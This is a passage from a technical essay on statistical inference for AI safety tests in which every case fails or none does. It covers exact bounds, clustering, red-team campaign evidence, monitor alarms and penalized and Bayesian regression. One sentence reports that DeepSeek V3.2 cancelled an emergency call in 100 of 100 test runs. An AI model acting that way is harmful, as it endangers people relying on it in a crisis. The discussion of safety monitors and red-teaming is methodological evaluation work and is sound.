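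Kaur measures evidence in bits, where one bit doubles or halves the odds. With 520 prompts and a harm rate of 0.1%, a clean result has 0.375 bits of evidence and a single harmful output has 0.625. At 1%, the clean result has 3.8 bits and the single harmful output has 2.8. Kaur correctly concludes that a clean result can be stronger evidence than an observed failure, but the two results don't conflict at 1%. A model with that harm rate would produce about five harmful outputs in 520, so seeing only one also favours the lower rate.

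These figures apply to prompts like those in the test. Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real user queries and found that the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the queries. The queries came from ordinary use, so the comparison doesn't show how well the benchmarks represent deliberate attacks.

### When the cases resemble one another

Test prompts are often variations on a few templates, and similar prompts tend to have the same outcome. Survey statisticians measure the resulting loss of information with the design effect:

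design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of cases per cluster (for example, per template) and ρ is the correlation between outcomes in the same cluster. The effective sample size is the number of cases divided by the design effect. With ten prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1.9, so 100 prompts have an effective sample size of about 53.

Real correlations can be much higher. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested a small mathematics model on questions generated from templates. The standard deviation of the score across draws of 100 questions was 2.7 percentage points when the questions came from 100 templates and 9.2 points when they came from ten. With ten templates, intervals that assumed independence contained the true score only about half the time. The correlation within a template was about 0.74, compared with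 a typical correlation below 0.04 for programming tasks from the same software repository.

Kaur advises against putting the effective sample size into the exact formula, which requires a whole number of independent trials, and recommends a beta-binomial model instead. In this model, each template has its own failure rate, drawn from a beta distribution. If the 100 failures came from ten templates with ten prompts each, the lower bound on the overall failure rate would depend on the correlation as follows:

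| Correlation within a template | One-sided 95% lower bound |
|---|---|
| 0 | 97.0% |
| 0.1 | 95.8% |
| 0.74 | 84.5% |
| 1 | 74.1% |

The all-failure set can't show which row applies, because estimating a correlation requires outcomes that vary. The usual corrections also fail, because clustered standard errors are zero when every outcome is the same, and scaling up an interval of zero width leaves its width at zero. Qiu estimates the correlation from other data, such as earlier systems' results on the same benchmark. Without such data, one can use the last row, which treats each template as a single case and is valid whatever the correlation, provided the templates are independent draws.

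Repeated runs of one prompt are an extreme form of clustering. DeepSeek V3.2 cancelled the emergency call in 100 of 100 runs, which shows a high failure rate in that scenario but counts as only one case when estimating the failure rate across scenarios. Reports don't always make clear whether they are counting prompts or responses. Kaur cites Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reports four failures among 328 prompts, with five responses sampled per prompt. This gives an interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of prompts that failed, but not for the share of responses that failed, which is what users would experience.

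### Why attack success is not enough

Repeated attacks on a model raise the same problem as a predictor tested only on failures. Suppose a red team runs an attack campaign against a new model and fails to elicit any harm. According to Kaur, the value of this result depends on two probabilities: the probability that the campaign succeeds against an unsafe model, and the probability that it succeeds against an acceptably safe one. Kaur illustrates this with invented numbers:

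| Success against an unsafe model | Success against a safe model | Factor by which one failed campaign cuts the odds that the model is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 9 |
| 90% | 85% | 1.5 |
| 90% | 90% | 1 |

The attack success rate on unsafe models, which is 90% in every row, corresponds to a predictor's sensitivity. The success rate on safe models corresponds to the false positive rate. One failed campaign from the first row is stronger evidence than five from the second, and about as strong as 4,400 clean prompts at a harm rate of 0.1%.

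Kaur counts a whole campaign as one trial, even if an expert sends 100 messages, each adapted to the last reply. Treating the messages as 100 independent trials would greatly exaggerate the evidence. Estimating the success rate on unsafe models requires a reference model known to have the dangerous capability. Kaur notes that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often their procedures succeed on them.

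### Adding prior knowledge about one rate

Prior knowledge can narrow a bound. For a single rate, the usual choice is a beta prior with two parameters, a and b. It acts like earlier data with a failures and b safe cases, and updating it is simple addition:

Beta(a, b) → Beta(a + failures, b + safe cases)

The mean of the result is its first parameter divided by the sum of its two parameters, and it is also the probability that the next case fails.

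When no failures have occurred, the choice of prior can decide the answer. Winkler, Smith and Fryback, in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (2002), consider a new contrast agent for medical imaging, which 167 patients received without a serious reaction. The old agent caused such reactions in 0.15% of patients. The results under three priors are:

| Prior | Mean risk after 0 of 167 | 95% upper limit |
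|---|---|---|
| Uniform, Beta(1, 1) | 0.59% | 1.8% |
| Jeffreys, Beta(0.5, 0.5) | 0.30% | 1.1% |
| Informative, Beta(0.042, 27.96) | 0.022% | 0.11% |

Statisticians call the uniform and Jeffreys priors "noninformative", yet the two give results that differ by a factor of two here. Both also assign a 50% prior probability to reaction rates above one half, which Winkler and colleagues consider absurd for a contrast agent. They chose the informative prior so that its mean matched the old agent's risk and 95% of its probability lay below five times that risk.

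Their prior puts about two thirds of its probability on risks below one in a million, which is why the mean falls from 0.15% to 0.022% after only 167 patients. The data alone hardly justify this sevenfold reduction, because 167 patients would have no reactions 78% of the time even if the new agent were exactly as risky as the old one. Matching a prior's mean and upper limit to expert opinion is not enough, and it is worth checking how much probability the prior puts on very low rates.

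### A monitor's first alarm

Winkler and colleagues became interested in the problem when Smith's newborn daughter, Casey, tested positive for a rare metabolic disorder. The screening programme had tested about 13,000 newborns, and hers was the first positive result. Smith, Winkler and Fryback (2000), in *The First Positive*, put the prevalence of the disorder at 1 in 250,000 and assumed that the test detected every true case. The unknown quantity was the false positive rate:

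| Estimate of the false positive rate | Value | Probability that Casey has the disorder |
|---|---|---|
| Observed share | 0 | 100% |
| Rule of three | 3 in 13,000 | 1.7% |
| Posterior mean | 1 in 14,000 | 5.3% |

(The 2002 paper gives 1.8% for the rule of three.) The posterior mean comes from a Beta(1, 999) prior, which Smith and colleagues chose after consulting the test's developers. They also tried a prior more concentrated around a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000, which gave a posterior mean of 1 in 2,300 and implies a 0.9% chance of disease. A prior with a mean of 1 in 4,000 gave a posterior mean of 1 in 30,000, which implies an 11% chance. One earlier false positive would have cut the original 5.3% to 2.7%. Follow-up tests showed that Casey did not have the disorder.

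The rule of three overstates the false positive rate here and so understates the chance that a child is ill, even though it is meant to be cautious. Winkler and colleagues therefore recommend being "candid" instead of "conservative". They recommend using the posterior mean to calculate the probability for the next case, and the whole posterior distribution for decisions such as whether to screen more people.

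The same calculation applies to a safety monitor that raises its first alarm after 13,000 safe runs. If one run in 10,000 fails and the monitor detects 90% of failures, the alarm has a 28% chance of being genuine when the false positive rate is set to its upper bound of 3 in 13,000. The chance is 56% with the posterior mean of 1 in 14,000. A team that used the upper bound to be careful would therefore be more likely to dismiss the alarm. The upper bound is the careful choice for a different decision, such as how many reviewers to hire to handle false alarms.

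Safe runs provide only the false positive rate, so the 90% detection rate has to come from failures collected elsewhere, and the failure rate from another source. If only one run in a million fails, the probability that the alarm is genuine falls from 56% to 1.2%. Smith and colleagues suggest that testing centres keep public counts of false positives, because early ones change the estimate so much. A developer could do the same for alarms by recording the outcome of every investigation.

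### New types of failure and tasks with several steps

The exact bound applies to whatever the tester counted as a failure. A developer who has already fixed the known problems may care more about the probability that the next run fails in a new way. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) provides an upper bound on this probability. The bound remains valid however often the developer checks it, even if they stop testing because it has become low enough. An ordinary 95% bound loses its guarantee under repeated checking, because each check is another chance to stop on a misleadingly good result.

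Li and colleagues' method works like a series of bets that the probability of a new type of failure is below some threshold. A run with no new type increases the stake, and a new type reduces it. A large enough stake is evidence that the probability is below the threshold. They tested the method on about 5,000 recorded sessions of coding agents, whose failures they had grouped into 538 types. On average, it took 3,045 sessions to certify that the chance of a new type was below 10%. Using automatic labels with occasional checks reduced the number of verified labels to 896 but required 8,943 sessions. A 10% chance is still high. Li and colleagues also acknowledge that if the harm from failures too rare to appear can be unlimited, no sampling method can limit the expected harm from them.

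Multi-step tasks need a further assumption about what happens after a failed attempt. Some evaluators divide a dangerous task into milestones and test an agent from a prepared starting point at each one. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) reanalyses a published test with four milestones, in which the agent failed all ten attempts at each. It calculates how many attempts an agent could make in deployment before its chance of completing the whole task might exceed 1%, with 97.5% confidence. The result is 185 attempts if every failure sends the agent back to the start, but only 10 if the agent keeps its progress.

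The difference arises because an agent that starts over needs four successes in a row, while one that keeps its progress needs only four in total. For a small success probability p at each milestone, the chance of completing the task within B attempts is roughly Bp⁴ if the agent starts over and (Bp)⁴/24 if it keeps its progress. Both answers assume that the agent is no more likely to succeed from the states it reaches in deployment than from the prepared ones. The test does not check this assumption, and Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues cite earlier work in which milestone-based estimates sometimes understated how often agents completed the full task.

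## Fit a penalized regression and check what drives the estimate

Exact bounds limit the failure rates but don't determine the slope. Analysts who want a slope often add a penalty on extreme coefficients to the regression, which can keep the estimates finite. This works well under ordinary separation, when the predictor splits the outcomes perfectly. When every case failed or none did, the most popular penalty also produces a finite slope, but that slope reflects how many prompts the predictor flagged, not whether the flags were right.

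### How Firth's penalty works

The statistician David Firth proposed this penalty in 1993 for another purpose. In small samples, maximum likelihood tends to put logistic coefficients too far from zero, and the penalty removes most of this bias. Kosmidis and Firth (2018), in *Jeffreys-prior penalty, finiteness and shrinkage in binomial-response generalized linear models*, write it as follows:

penalized log-likelihood = log-likelihood + ½ log |X′WX|

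X is the table of predictor values, with a column of ones for the intercept, and W contains p(1 − p) for each case, where p is its fitted failure probability. The product X′WX is the Fisher information, which measures how precisely data of this kind would determine the coefficients, and the vertical bars denote its determinant. For a yes/no flag, the determinant has a simple form:

|X′WX| = n₁p₁(1 − p₁) × n₀p₀(1 − p₀)

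Here n₁ and p₁ are the number of flagged cases and their failure probability, and n₀ and p₀ are the same for unflagged cases. The product p(1 − p) is largest when p is one half and shrinks to zero as p approaches 0 or 1. In the all-failure set, raising the intercept increases the log-likelihood, but never above zero, while the logarithm of the determinant falls without limit. Beyond some point, the penalty lowers the penalized log-likelihood by more than the better fit raises it, so the best intercept is finite.

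The same change appears in the equations that the estimates solve. Maximum likelihood chooses coefficients for which the residuals y − p, multiplied by each column of X and added up over the cases, come to zero. Firth's version adds a term to each residual:

Σ [y − p + h(½ − p)] x = 0

The weight h is the case's leverage, which is high when its predictor values are unusual. The leverages add up to the number of coefficients. Puhr, Heinze and colleagues (2016) explain in *Firth's logistic regression with rare events* that Firth's penalty is equivalent to adding two artificial cases for each real one, with the same predictor values. One is a failure and the other a safe case, and each has a weight of h/2.

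In Bayesian terms, the penalty is the logarithm of the Jeffreys prior, and Firth's estimate is the peak of the resulting posterior distribution. With a yes/no flag, this amounts to a separate Beta(0.5, 0.5) prior on each group's failure rate.

Heinze and Schemper recommended the method for separation in 2002, after it gave finite estimates throughout their extensive simulations. They conjectured that it would do so for any data. Kosmidis and Firth later showed that the determinant shrinks to zero along any path on which a coefficient goes to infinity. Ogawa and Tomo found a gap in that argument, because it didn't show that the determinant shrinks uniformly in all directions, and they proved that it does. The penalized log-likelihood is therefore lower everywhere outside a large enough ball around zero than at zero itself. Because it is continuous, it reaches its maximum at a finite point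 inside the ball. The proof uses only one fact about the outcomes, which is that the log-likelihood can't exceed zero.

In Heinze and Schemper's example, a study of 79 women with endometrial cancer, every patient whose tumour showed new blood vessel growth had a high-grade tumour, so maximum likelihood gave an infinite coefficient. *Tuning in ridge logistic regression to solve separation* (Šinkovec, Geroldinger and colleagues, 2020) reports that Firth's method gives a log odds ratio of 4.34, with a 95% interval from 2.23 to 9.21, when vessel growth is the only predictor. Patients without vessel growth had tumours of both grades, so the data determine the direction of the effect and the penalty only limits its size.

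### Half a case in each cell

With a yes/no flag, the leverages add up to 1 within each group. The artificial cases therefore add half a failure and half a safe case to the flagged group, and the same to the unflagged group. The all-failure set becomes:

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Failures | 80.5 | 20.5 |
| Safe cases | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The odds ratio is (80.5/0.5) / (20.5/0.5). The halves cancel, leaving 80.5/20.5, or about 3.9. This is the ratio of the group sizes after adding half a case to each, so it does not show that a flag nearly quadruples the odds of failure.

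The table below compares this result with other data sets of 100 prompts, each with 80 flagged. The Wald intervals use the log odds ratio plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, calculated from the adjusted counts.

| Data | Odds ratio | 95% Wald interval |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 prompts failed | 3.9 | 0.08 to 204 |
| No prompt failed | 0.25 | 0.005 to 13 |
| One safe case, unflagged | 12.4 | 0.5 to 316 |
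| One safe case, flagged | 1.3 | 0.05 to 33 |
| Perfect separation: all flagged prompts failed, all unflagged were safe | 6,601 | 127 to 343,000 |

With the same 80 flags, the predictor looks helpful when every case fails and harmful when none does. A single safe case can triple the estimate or cut it to a third. Under perfect separation, the interval is just as wide on the log scale, but it lies far above 1 because the outcomes match the flags.

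Kosmidis and Firth prove that Firth's penalty pulls the failure probabilities towards one half, which usually, but not always, shrinks the coefficients towards zero. As with the uniform priors of Bowyer and colleagues, the pull is stronger on the smaller group, so Firth's method estimates a failure rate of 99.4% for flagged prompts and 97.6% for unflagged ones.

An analyst who turns a score into a flag can therefore get almost any estimate by moving the threshold. In the earlier example, thresholds of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.8 flagged 95, 80 and 40 of the 100 failures, which would give odds ratios of 17.4, 3.9 and 0.67.

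The wide interval is a useful warning, but unlike an ordinary confidence interval, it doesn't get meaningfully narrower with more data if every prompt fails. With a hundred times as much data, where all 10,000 prompts failed and the predictor flagged 8,000 of them, the odds ratio would be 4.0 and the interval 0.08 to 202.

Heinze and Schemper preferred profile penalized likelihood intervals, which need not be symmetric. For the all-failure set, that interval is even wider, about 0.02 to 735, and the matching test of a zero slope has a p-value of 0.51. But this test can also give a statistically significant result purely because the groups differ greatly in size. If a predictor flagged 1,000 prompts and left 3 unflagged, and all 1,003 failed, the p-value would be 0.04.

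### How the predictor's skew sets the sign

A continuous score has no cells to add half a case to, but one can still find out which way the penalty pushes the slope by fixing the slope at zero and checking whether the penalized log-likelihood rises towards positive or negative slopes.

With a zero slope, all n prompts in the all-failure set have the same failure probability p, and the intercept's equation gives p = (n + 1)/(n + 2). Let m be the mean of the predictor. The leverage of a case with score x is then

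h = 1/n + (x − m)² / Σ(x − m)²

The slope's equation has one part from the data and one from the penalty. The data part is (1 − p) Σ(x − m), which is zero because deviations from a mean cancel out. The outcomes therefore give no push in either direction. Inserting the leverage into the penalty part leaves

push on the slope = (½ − p) × Σ(x − m)³ / Σ(x − m)²

The numerator is n times the predictor's third central moment, which is positive if the scores have a long tail on the high side and negative if the long tail is on the low side. When every case fails, p is above one half, so the first factor is negative. The penalized likelihood then rises towards positive slopes if the long tail is on the low side, and towards negative slopes if it is on the high side. When no case fails, p is 1/(n + 2), so both directions reverse.

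For a yes/no flag, the ratio of sums equals 1 minus twice the share of cases flagged. If the predictor flags 80% of cases, the ratio is −0.6, which gives the positive slope found above. If it flags exactly half, the ratio is zero and the odds ratio is 1. For a continuous score, the estimate usually lies on the side towards which the likelihood rises, but if the scores are distributed very irregularly, the likelihood could have a higher peak on the other side.

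In a large set where every case failed, you can also approximate the slope b by giving each case a weight of e^(−bx), where x is its score, and finding the b for which the weighted scores have a third central moment of zero. With 80 flagged and 20 unflagged prompts, the two groups must have equal total weight, so e^b is 4, close to the exact value of 3.9.

Skew depends on the scale of measurement, so transforming the risk score can reverse the direction of the estimate even when the prompts stay in the same order. Suppose a third of the prompts in a large all-failure set have a risk score of 0.01, a third 0.3 and a third 0.9. Firth's method estimates that the odds of failure are about 0.6 times as high at 0.9 as at 0.01. If the analyst uses the logarithm of the score, the estimated odds are about 1.9 times as high at 0.9 as at 0.01.

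### Ridge and log-F penalties

Other common penalties act directly on the coefficients. Ridge regression subtracts λb²/2 from the log-likelihood, where b is the slope and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The log-F(1,1) penalty adds the logarithm of e^(b/2)/(1 + e^b), which is equivalent to adding half a failure and half a safe case whose log-odds of failure equal b. Both penalties pull b toward zero. The usual advice is to leave the intercept out of the penalty so that the average predicted probability matches the observed rate. Puhr and colleagues do this, as do Šinkovec and colleagues.

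In the all-failure set, following this advice gives a slope of zero and an infinite intercept. Every slope can fit the data equally well, so the penalty alone determines the slope, and the penalty is smallest at zero. Someone might then report that the predictor has no effect, which would be as unfounded as reporting an odds ratio of 3.9.

The intervals also depend only on the penalty. For the log-F penalty, the 95% profile interval for the odds ratio is 1/184 to 184. For ridge regression, it is 0.14 to 7.1 if λ is 1, and 0.65 to 1.55 if λ is 20. A stronger penalty narrows the interval around 1, which would look like firmer evidence that the predictor is useless.

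Analysts often choose λ by cross-validation, where they fit the model without some cases and pick the λ that best predicts those cases. Here every λ gives a predicted failure probability of 1 for each omitted prompt, and every prediction is right, so the results give analysts no basis for choosing λ.

Penalizing the intercept as well makes both estimates finite, but the answer then depends on how the analyst codes the flag. With a ridge penalty of λ = 1 on both coefficients, the all-failure set gives these results:

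| Value for flagged prompts | Value for unflagged prompts | Odds ratio, flagged against unflagged |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 4.0 |
| 0.2 | −0.8 | 1.0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.63 |

The three codings describe the same flags. In the first row, increasing the slope raises the failure probability of the flagged prompts without a further increase in the intercept, so the fit puts some of the increase into the slope. In the last row, the same happens with the unflagged prompts. The middle row centres the flag on its mean, so the two groups' effects on the slope cancel out. Firth's method gives 3.9 for all three codings because shifting or rescaling a predictor doesn't change its penalty. This is an advantage in ordinary use, but it doesn't make the 3.9 more informative.

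### Corrections that restore the observed failure rate

Firth's pull towards one half also distorts predictions when an outcome is rare. Puhr and colleagues illustrate this with 105 people, of whom 100 lack a risk factor and 5 have it. The event occurs in 5 of the 100 and in 1 of the 5. They propose two corrections, FLIC and FLAC, which give these predicted probabilities:

| Method | Without the risk factor | With the risk factor | Average |
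|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 5% | 20% | 5.71% |
| Firth | 5.44% | 25% | 6.38% |
| FLIC | 4.86% | 22.82% | 5.71% |
| FLAC | 5.16% | 16.83% | 5.71% |

FLIC (Firth's logistic regression with intercept correction) keeps Firth's slopes and re-estimates the intercept by ordinary maximum likelihood. FLAC (Firth's logistic regression with added covariate) combines the real and artificial cases in one data set and adds a variable that marks which are artificial. This lets the artificial cases have their own failure rate, so they no longer distort the rate for the real ones.

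In the all-failure set, the observed failure rate is 100%. A logistic regression can only match that rate with an infinite intercept, so both corrections undo the main benefit of the penalty. FLIC keeps the odds ratio of 3.9, but FLAC changes it to 1. In FLAC, any slope fits the real cases once the intercept is high enough, so the artificial cases determine the slope, and they are split evenly between failures and safe cases in both groups.

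*On the use of G-computation in small randomized controlled trials* (2026) considers a related repair for clinical trials. It enters the log-odds predicted by a Firth or Bayesian model as a fixed term in a second, unpenalized regression, along with an intercept and the treatment. If every patient had the same outcome, the second regression would again fit equally well with any treatment effect.

### Why the simulation evidence does not carry over

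Penalized regression has performed well in simulations, but the simulated data contained both outcomes. Puhr and colleagues simulated 45 scenarios with ten predictors, 500 to 3,000 cases and event rates of 1% to 10%. Firth's method overestimated the event rate by up to 19.4%. FLIC and FLAC removed this error and predicted individual risks more accurately. Ridge regression had the smallest prediction error in 44 of the 45 scenarios, but its confidence intervals were unreliable.

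These scenarios all had more than 20 expected events, and the chance that a simulated data set contained no events was below one in 100 billion. Even ordinary separation occurred in at most 4 of the 1,000 data sets per scenario, and Puhr and colleagues excluded those to keep the comparison fair.

Šinkovec and colleagues studied separation by simulating data sets of 80 to 500 cases with a 10% event rate. Separation occurred in 0.2% to 82.2% of them, depending on the scenario. Firth's estimates stayed reliable throughout. Ridge regression often did badly when λ was chosen by standard criteria, because a perfectly separated data set seems to need no penalty. For the predictor causing the separation, nominal 95% intervals contained the true coefficient as little as 19% of the time under one criterion.

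Their own criterion sets λ to minimize the estimated error of the coefficients. It always gives some shrinkage, and it beat Firth's method in some of the smallest samples. But even with 80 cases, only about one simulated data set in 4,600 would have had no events, so such data sets were too rare to affect the averages.

*Assessing Covariate-Adjusted Risk Differences in Small-Sample Clinical Trials* (Schnuerch, Ocampo and colleagues, 2026) reports simulations of trials with 30 to 150 patients, with 50,000 runs per scenario. Firth's method with the FLIC correction underestimated real treatment effects and had low power in small samples, but its 95% intervals contained the true effect about 95% of the time. The Mantel-Haenszel test failed when all patients had the same outcome, which happened in about 0.16% of runs, all with 30 patients. Schnuerch and colleagues excluded those runs and left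 outcome rates close to 0 or 1 to future work.

A method can have accurate intervals on average and still be uninformative for the rare data set in which every case has the same outcome. For the all-failure set, Firth's estimate will be close to the truth only if the true odds ratio happens to be near 3.9.

Kosmidis and Firth also point out that a fixed set of prompts has finitely many possible patterns of outcomes, which limits how high the estimate and its interval can go, even when both outcomes occur. With 80 flagged and 20 unflagged prompts, the highest Wald interval comes from perfect separation and ends at 343,000, so no result could give an interval containing a true odds ratio of a million. They note that profile intervals have the same defect.

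### Reading very large coefficients

Firth's method can be used when one group always has the same outcome but the other doesn't, as in *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (Chandramouli and Gernand, 2026). Chandramouli and Gernand asked models to choose between a sure option and a gamble, with the results described as either gains or losses. In some conditions, a model could first read up to four cards with more information. They used Firth's method because some models always chose the sure option under gain wording.

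For GPT-4.1 without cards, the estimated effect of loss wording was −10.1 on the log-odds scale, with an interval from −13.2 to −7.0. Taken literally, loss wording cut the odds of choosing the sure option by a factor of about 24,000. The difference in percentages was also large, at 59 points, but much less extreme. For GPT-4o-mini, the coefficient grew in size from −4.1 without cards to −7.1 with four, even though the difference in percentages fell from 67 to 58 points. With four cards, the model chose the sure option in every gain-worded run, which inflated the coefficient.

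Chandramouli and Gernand therefore warn readers to compare the signs and intervals of such coefficients, not their sizes. This advice is sensible for their data because the models sometimes gambled under loss wording, which determines the sign. In single-class data, the sign is no more reliable than the size, since the same flags gave odds ratios of 3.9 and 0.25.

Here, varying the strength of the penalty makes the estimate look more robust than it is. Firth's penalty has a weight of ½, which adds half a case to each cell, and a weight of 0.1 adds a tenth of a case. In the all-failure set, the odds ratio is 3.4 with a weight of 5, 3.9 with the usual ½ and 3.99 with 0.1, and it approaches 4 as the weight approaches zero. The estimate barely changes only because the group sizes stay the same.

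A better check is to shuffle the flags at random among the prompts and refit the model. In the all-failure set, every shuffle gives exactly 3.9, so the estimate can't depend on which prompts the predictor flagged. In the perfectly separated set, a typical shuffle reduces the odds ratio from 6,601 to about 1. The same check works for continuous scores and for any penalty.

It also helps to test for separation before choosing a remedy. Rusch, Sablica and Hornik (2026), in *Overlapped We Stand, Separated We Fall*, recommend doing this in every analysis of categorical outcomes and provide software that identifies the predictors and cases responsible. They list Firth's method, ridge regression and log-F among the possible remedies, but also mention Geyer's view that such methods don't really solve the problem of inference.

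## Fit a Bayesian model and test how much the prior decides

Firth's penalty is the logarithm of a prior distribution, so anyone who uses it has chosen a prior, usually by accepting a software default. In an explicitly Bayesian model, the analyst states how plausible each combination of intercept and slope was before the test. Bayes' rule then combines this prior with the likelihood to give a posterior distribution. If every case has the same outcome, the posterior for the slope comes almost entirely from the prior, and several standard checks can miss this.

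### Why flat priors fail

A flat prior treats every real value of a coefficient as equally plausible. The posterior is then the likelihood divided by its total over all intercepts and slopes. In the all-failure set, the likelihood approaches 1 at every slope as the intercept rises, so this total is infinite. The division is therefore impossible, and the posterior is called improper.

Wang and Roy (2018), in *Geometric ergodicity of Pólya-Gamma Gibbs sampler for Bayesian logistic regression*, restate the exact condition for a proper posterior under flat priors, which Chen and Shao proved in 2001. The condition applies to the table of predictor values after each failure's row is multiplied by −1. No column can be redundant, and some set of strictly positive row weights must make every column add up to zero. When every case failed, the intercept column contains only −1s, so no positive weights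 can make it add up to zero. The condition also fails under ordinary separation.

Software may not reveal that the posterior is improper. A Gibbs sampler, which draws random coefficient values in turn to approximate the posterior, can still run and print averages, but Wang and Roy note that these averages do not converge to a posterior mean.

Tak and Morris (2015), in *Data-dependent Posterior Propriety of Bayesian Beta-Binomial-Logit Model*, found published models with improper posteriors and incorrect statements about when a posterior is proper, including one in a standard textbook. Their simplest example has two biased coins, each tossed twice, with a flat prior on the intercept. The posterior is proper unless all four tosses are heads or all four are tails.

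With a proper prior, whose total probability is 1, the posterior always exists because the likelihood never exceeds 1. But where the likelihood is flat, the posterior has the same shape as the prior. Carlisle Rainey proved a version of this for separated data in the *Technical Appendix for "Dealing with Separation in Logistic Regression Models"* (2016). If the likelihood keeps rising as a coefficient grows, the posterior is proportional to the prior at very large values. Under perfect separation, the prior therefore determines only how large a positive slope can be, while in the all-failure set it also determines the slope's sign.

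### Weakly informative defaults

The best-known default comes from Gelman, Jakulin and colleagues (2008), in *A weakly informative default prior distribution for logistic and other regression models*. They start from the observation that real effects are rarely enormous. A change of 5 in the log-odds moves a probability from about 0.01 to 0.5, or from 0.5 to 0.99, and few predictors do more than that. Their procedure has two steps:

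- Shift each yes/no predictor to have a mean of zero, and rescale each numerical one to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.5.
- Give each slope a Cauchy prior centred on zero with a scale of 2.5, and the intercept one with a scale of 10.

The Cauchy distribution is bell-shaped with very heavy tails, so it favours moderate slopes but allows an occasional huge one. The wider prior on the intercept allows for very rare outcomes.

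One example comes from a series of US election surveys. In 1964, none of the 87 Black respondents supported the Republican candidate, Barry Goldwater. *Regression and Other Stories* (Gelman, Hill and Vehtari, 2020) reports that R estimated the coefficient for being Black as −16.8, with a standard error of 420. The default prior gave a reasonable value for 1964 and left the other years nearly unchanged. Other respondents did support Goldwater, so this is ordinary separation, and the data determined the coefficient's sign.

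Gelman, Jakulin and colleagues also compared priors by cross-validation on 45 public data sets. A Cauchy prior with scale 0.75 predicted best on average, but they chose a scale of 2.5 to be more cautious. The share of cases with the outcome of interest ranged from 13% to 79% across the data sets, so the comparison is weak evidence about data with only one outcome.

In the blog post *cauchy priors for logistic regression coefficients* (2015), a response to the paper by Ghosh, Li and Mitra, Gelman no longer recommends the Cauchy prior as a first choice. He suggests that a normal prior with a standard deviation of 1 often makes more sense.

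### When a Cauchy prior has no posterior mean

Ghosh and colleagues proved that, under independent Cauchy priors, a coefficient has a posterior mean if and only if its column in the predictor table is not what they call a solitary separator. A solitary separator's values are zero or more for every failure and zero or less for every safe case, or the reverse. Such a column splits the outcomes at zero without help from any other column, including the intercept.

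In single-class data, the intercept is always a solitary separator, because its column is 1 for every case and no case has the other outcome. Under a Cauchy prior, its posterior mean therefore doesn't exist. For large intercept values a, the posterior density falls off only as fast as the prior, in proportion to 1/a². The mean is the integral of a times this density, and that integral is infinite because the product falls off only as 1/a.

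A flag coded 1 and 0 is also a solitary separator here, as is any risk score between 0 and 1, because no value is negative. Centring solves the problem for these predictors. In the running example, the flag becomes 0.2 for flagged prompts and −0.8 for unflagged ones. Both groups failed, so failures now fall on both sides of zero and the flag is no longer a solitary separator. The slope then has a posterior mean, but the intercept still doesn't, because centring its column of ones would turn every entry into zero.

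Software will print a posterior mean even when none exists. In a simulation by Ghosh and colleagues with a solitary separator, the running average of the separator's coefficient was still diverging after a million draws. The posterior is proper, so its medians and intervals do exist.

Normal priors, and t priors with more than one degree of freedom, guarantee that every posterior mean exists. Ghosh and colleagues recommend normal priors for a full Bayesian analysis of separated data. On a set of heart scans, one coefficient had a posterior mean of 10.0 with Cauchy priors and 2.7 with normal priors, while the misclassification rate on test cases changed only from 27.3% to 25.1%. In single-class data, switching to a normal prior makes the posterior mean finite, but the prior still determines its value.

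### How group sizes produce a probability of 79%

The model that Bowyer and colleagues recommend avoids regression coefficients and gives flagged and unflagged prompts separate failure rates, p₁ and p₀, with independent uniform priors. After 80 failures in 80 flagged prompts and 20 in 20 unflagged ones, the posteriors are Beta(81, 1) and Beta(21, 1). The density of p₁ is 81p⁸⁰, and the probability that p₀ lies below any value p is p²¹. The probability that flagged prompts fail more often is therefore

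P(p₁ > p₀) = ∫ 81p⁸⁰ × p²¹ dp = 81/102 = 79%

with the integral running from 0 to 1. In the no-failure set, the same calculation gives 21/102, or 21%.

The rise in probability from 50% before the test to 79% comes only from the group sizes, though it looks like moderate evidence for the predictor. Beta(81, 1) is also the distribution of the largest of 81 random numbers between 0 and 1, and Beta(21, 1) is the distribution of the largest of 21. The 79% is therefore the chance that the largest of all 102 numbers is in the group of 81, which is 81/102. If n₁ prompts are flagged, n₀ are not, and all of them fail, the probability is (n₁ + 1)/(n₁ + n₀ + 2). A predictor that flagged 99 of 100 prompts at random would reach 98%.

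The model's weak point is its assumption that the two rates are independent. A strong attack that makes every prompt fail presumably raises both.

With 10,000 failures and 8,000 flags, the probability would still be only 80%.

### Checks on the prior

A common check is to plot the prior and posterior for the slope on the same axes. If the curves coincide, the data added no information about the slope. Suppose the slope has a normal prior with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2.5, the intercept has a normal prior with a standard deviation of 10, and the flag is centred. Fitting the model to the all-failure set gives the slope a posterior with a mean of about −0.1 and a standard deviation of 2.4, so the curves nearly coincide.

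But the curves can also separate when the data have nothing to say about the slope. With a standard deviation of 2.5 for the intercept and the flag coded 1 and 0, the posterior mean is about 2.0 and the standard deviation 1.8. To find out where such a shift comes from, vary the intercept's prior and the coding of the flag. The table gives the approximate probability that flagged prompts have the higher odds of failure:

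| Value for flagged and unflagged prompts | Intercept prior SD 2.5 | Intercept prior SD 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | 87% | 58% |
| 0.2 and −0.8 | 45% | 49% |
| 0 and 1 | 32% | 47% |

The data and the slope's prior are the same in all six cells. A normal prior acts like a ridge penalty, so the coding matters for the same reason it did when the ridge penalty included the intercept. If the intercept's prior has a standard deviation of 100, all three codings give 50% or 51%.

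Power-scaling is a more automatic check. *Detecting and diagnosing prior and likelihood sensitivity with power-scaling* (2021) proposes raising the prior or the likelihood to a power close to 1 and seeing how far the posterior moves. Squaring the likelihood, which is roughly like doubling the data, moves the 79% only to 80%. A uniform prior stays uniform when raised to any power, so the check finds no sensitivity to the prior, even though that prior produced the answer. The paper warns that finding no sensitivity rules out only sensitivity to power-scaling.

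On the log-odds scale, the same uniform prior is no longer flat, and raising it to a power c turns it into Beta(c, c):

| Prior on each group's failure rate | Probability that flagged prompts fail more often |
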